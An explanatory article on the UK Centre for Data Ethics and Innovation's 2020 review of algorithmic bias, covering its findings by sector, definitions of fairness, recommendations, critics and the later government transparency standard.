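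Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh led a summary of the literature. The Centre also called for evidence, interviewed companies in finance and recruitment, and met regulators, police forces and campaigners. It commissioned Faculty's technical study and a study of policing from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. Deltapoll surveyed the public, and the Behavioural Insights Team ran an experiment on attitudes to banking. The Centre's list of evidence includes no test of a tool in use, so much of what it knew about particular products came from the firms that made or used them.

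### What the Centre found in each sector

In recruitment, human decisions were already a poor standard. The Centre cited UK research in which candidates from ethnic minorities had to send up to 60 per cent more applications than white candidates to get a positive reply. About 40 per cent of HR departments in international companies were already using AI. Most of the companies the Centre interviewed tested their tools for bias themselves, and only some had the results independently checked. Many used the American "four-fifths rule", which has no force in UK law and treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's.

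Financial firms had more experience. In a 2019 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two thirds of the firms that replied were using machine learning somewhere in their business. Most banks still used logistic regression for credit scores, an older statistical method that is easier to explain to customers. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, people moved twice as much money away from banks with loan algorithms when they learned that the algorithms used social media data or information that could reveal sex or ethnicity. Some participants, however, thought it fair to use such information if it made the decision more accurate.

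Police forces had few algorithmic tools in operation. Twelve of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using or developing software to forecast where crime would happen. The Centre knew of no evidence that British police algorithms were racially biased, but this is only mildly reassuring, since there was also little evidence that the tools worked. The data were a concern because police records partly reflect whom officers choose to stop. Home Office figures showed that Black people were 9.7 times more likely than white people to be stopped and searched.

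The Centre struggled to establish which councils were using which software. It cited a Guardian investigation that found at least 140 of 408 councils had paid for software to detect benefit fraud, identify children at risk or allocate school places. Researchers at Cardiff University had tried freedom of information requests, but councils delayed or never answered a fifth of them. The Centre also heard of councils that held off buying predictive software because they could not afford to help the people it would identify.

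### How bias gets into a decision

Many systems learn from past decisions and repeat the bias in them. The Centre gave the example of a British medical school that the Commission for Racial Equality found guilty of discrimination in 1988. The school used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. Its developers had designed it to match the choices of admissions staff, which it did with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy. The program was biased against women and people with non-European names, though the school still admitted a higher proportion of non-European students than most other London medical schools. The Centre thought nobody could have proved the staff's bias without the program.

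Past decisions can also distort the outcome that a system tries to predict. A program meant to estimate who will reoffend may instead estimate who will be caught. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have longer criminal records than people elsewhere who behave the same way, and the program will rate them as riskier. If the police respond by sending more officers, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests will go into the data for the next version.

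Unrepresentative data causes a different problem. A company that has never hired a woman has no female employees for a hiring program to learn from, so the program will probably judge women less accurately, even if nobody at the company is prejudiced. The Centre blamed unbalanced data for much of the difference in how accurately some facial recognition systems identify people of different ethnic groups.

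Bias can also enter through proxies, data that stand in for a protected characteristic. Postcode is partly a proxy for race, because ethnic groups are not evenly spread across the country. Length of service can be a proxy for sex, because more women than men take career breaks. One company's model treated the name Jared as a sign of a good candidate.

This is why deleting sex or race from the data rarely works. The proxies are still there, and a machine learning system can find combinations of them that no person would notice. After the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not set prices by sex, for example, British car insurers turned to occupation, car model, engine size and records of how people drove. Men still paid significantly more. Some of the difference may be fair, since engine size affects the cost of damage as well as being a proxy for sex. But when the Centre wrote,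 no court had decided at what point such pricing became indirect discrimination.

Deleting the characteristic also makes bias harder to detect. A bank that does not know which of its customers are women cannot easily tell whether it treats them worse. Several organisations wrongly told the Centre that data protection law prevented them from collecting such information. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use sensitive data to monitor equality, though that provision does not let them use it to make decisions about individuals. The public seems to accept this in hiring. The Centre's *An overview of the CDEI's review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) reports that supporters of using data on ethnicity to tackle bias in recruitment outnumbered opponents by 59 percentage points.

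### Why fairness needs a definition

A hypothetical example shows why good data is not enough. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for jobs, and 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second are qualified. An employer that can identify the qualified applicants perfectly could choose exactly those 100, or it could choose 50 people from each group, taking qualified people first.

| First group / second group | Choose exactly the qualified | Choose 50 from each group |
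|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 |

The first method treats equally qualified people alike, but it fails the American four-fifths rule because one group's success rate, 40 per cent, is only two thirds of the other's, 60 per cent. The second method gives both groups the same success rate by rejecting ten qualified people in one group and accepting ten unqualified people in the other. In the UK, a quota of this kind based on a protected characteristic would usually be unlawful.

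The arithmetic cannot show which method is fairer. If the employer's test underrates people in the second group, the figure of 40 is biased, and choosing "exactly the qualified" would repeat the error. If the test is accurate, the gap may come from unequal schooling, and people disagree about how much an employer should make up for that.

A developer has to define fairness to build a fair model, whereas a human recruiter can judge each case without a definition. In its preface to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's review, the board noted that definitions of fairness often contradict each other, with "no formula for deciding which is correct". It concluded that data scientists should not choose the definition alone, because the choice would be legitimate only if society accepted it.

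The board had wanted the review to make clear that an unbiased decision may still be unfair. According to the Centre, a fair decision also has to be reasonable and take account of a person's circumstances. An employer who hired by lottery would treat both groups in the example equally, but few people would call that fair.

### What Faculty compared

Faculty compared the mathematical definitions of fairness and the techniques for achieving them. According to the Centre, it found four definitions the most practical for developers, because they rely on measured outcomes and simple comparisons between groups:

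- Demographic parity means that each group has the same chance of selection.
- Conditional demographic parity means that the chances are equal once the developer has allowed for a legitimate difference, such as income in a loan decision.
- Equalised odds means that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in every group, and so do unqualified people.
- Calibration means that a score is equally reliable for every group.

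In the example, choosing 50 people from each group satisfies demographic parity but not equalised odds. Choosing every qualified person and no one else satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity. It also satisfies calibration, but only because the employer makes no mistakes.

Equalised odds and calibration can also conflict when predictions contain mistakes, as real ones do. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of the people whom a program labels "high risk" reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those it labels "low risk", so the labels are calibrated. If the program labels 50 of 100 people in one group high risk, it will wrongly label 20 of the 60 who do not reoffend, or 33 per cent. If it labels 25 of 100 people in the other group high risk, it will wrongly label 10 of the 70 who do not reoffend, or 14 per cent.

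The Centre cited COMPAS, a program used in American criminal justice, as a real example. A given score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants. But the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high risk score. Both findings can be true when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that the police arrest one group more readily.

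Faculty also grouped the techniques by when developers use them. Developers can alter the training data, change what the model is trained to optimise, or adjust its results afterwards. Adjusting the results is often simplest, because it does not require a new model, but it leaves the cause of the bias in place. The Centre warned that some techniques might break equality law. Giving men and women different pass marks could be direct discrimination, even if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Rebalancing unrepresentative data is probably lawful.

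The study did not produce a single best method, and the Centre found no clear framework for choosing between definitions. Faculty's *The CDEI algorithmic bias report is a significant step forward* (2020) argues that practitioners often ignore ethical principles and need technical standards, which the company had drafted for the review. Faculty had a commercial interest in this kind of work, but it accepted that private companies should not set such standards on their own.

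### What the Centre recommended

The Centre's most ambitious proposal was a mandatory duty on all public sector organisations to publish information about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about people. They would have to explain why they chose to use the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the decision and what they had done to make it fair. The Centre also asked ministers to:

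- issue guidance on how the Equality Act applies to algorithms, including which ways of correcting bias are lawful
- write national guidance for councils that buy or build these tools
- settle which national bodies were responsible for data analytics in policing
- put minimum ethical standards for AI into the government's model contracts.

The recommendations to regulators were mostly about enforcement. The Centre called for regulators to coordinate their work and for the Equality and Human Rights Commission to be able to investigate algorithmic discrimination. It gave companies advice rather than formal recommendations, saying they should measure how their decisions affect different groups, correct any unjustified differences and hire a more diverse workforce, which Sharma had long argued for.

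The Centre opposed a special law or regulator for algorithmic bias because it did not want different standards for human and automated decisions. A court ruling in August 2020 gave some support to its view that existing law could deal with the problem. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased, although there was no evidence of bias. But the Centre knew of no other Equality Act challenge to the use of AI in decisions. It accepted that ministers might have to change the law if guidance proved inadequate.

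### Was guidance enough?

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020), the head of the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, responded to the review. She declared an interest as one of its three independent advisers, with Reuben Binns and Robin Allen QC. She supported the findings, particularly the call for organisations to look for harm before it happens, but thought that voluntary guidance had failed and that more of it would fail too. She wanted an Accountability for Algorithms Act covering both public and private organisations, and criticised the Centre for limiting its transparency duty to the public sector.

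The version on her institute's website is sharper. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020), she argues that the word "bias" suggests individual prejudice, and that the review's focus on it drew attention away from systems that compound existing inequality. This is a little unfair to the Centre, which defined bias to include the effects of historical inequality. Her case against relying on guidance is stronger, and the Centre's research supports it. The Information Commissioner's Office had told employers to give rejected candidates a simple way to request human review of an automated decision, but the Centre found that employers rarely did. The Centre recommended that the regulator find out why and consider updating the guidance.

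RUSI welcomed the review, as Faculty did. Both had worked on it, so their praise is weak evidence of its quality.

The 2020 exam dispute caused another difficulty because Taylor also chaired Ofqual, the exams regulator in England. When the pandemic closed exam halls, governments across the UK combined teachers' assessments with a statistical process meant to keep grades in line with previous years, then changed course after heavy criticism. According to a note in the Centre's review, Taylor stepped away from any changes to the final version after the controversy, and the Centre had no direct role in assessing Ofqual's approach.

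This was a sensible way to handle the conflict of interest, but it left the government's advisers on algorithmic bias with little to say about the case that had brought the subject to public attention. The review lists five ideas of fairness relevant to the grades, such as fairness between schools and between year groups, but does not assess how well Ofqual had balanced them. The dispute seems to have had only a small effect on general attitudes to algorithms. Among people who knew that organisations used algorithms to support decisions, the share opposed in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm rose from 19 per cent before August to 23 per cent in October.

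### The transparency standard

The government published its first Algorithmic Transparency Standard in November 2021. Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) describes plans to pilot it with public bodies over the following months, starting with tools that deal directly with the public, such as chatbots, and tools that influence decisions. Participation was voluntary. In February 2024, ministers announced that the standard would become a requirement for all central government departments, intending to extend it to the wider public sector over time, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*.

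Officials began introducing the requirement in March 2024. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) announced a new public website for the records that month. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the detailed rules in December. Departments had to list their algorithmic tools and work out which ones the rules covered. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions a tool that gives people a rebate on their energy bills without requiring them to apply.

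The requirement is government policy and covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect, as well as tools that interact directly with the public. It is weaker than it sounds, because the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* requires a department either to publish a record or to show how it plans to publish one.

The wider public sector, including councils and police forces, still does not have to publish anything, although the government encourages it to take part. Data in Government includes among its examples a tool that Camden Council uses to find tenants who are falling behind on their rent. Most recruitment and financial services are private, so they are outside the requirement too. The rule that came out of the bias review therefore leaves out most of the decisions the Centre studied.

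The gap is clearest in policing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in its *Response* to an information request that it had received only two records from police forces, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley Police and one from West Midlands Police. It explained that the police are operationally independent of government and that the standard was not mandatory for them.

The Centre followed up some of its other proposals itself, starting a programme on AI assurance and working with police forces on the ethics of data analytics. The guidance on equality law was for ministers to issue, so the Centre, as an adviser, could only offer to help with it.

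Campaigners were still asking for binding rules in September 2026. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI*, the Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, called public sector adoption of AI opaque and unaccountable, and urged the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to regulate it in line with human rights. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs each wrote a foreword to the group's report.
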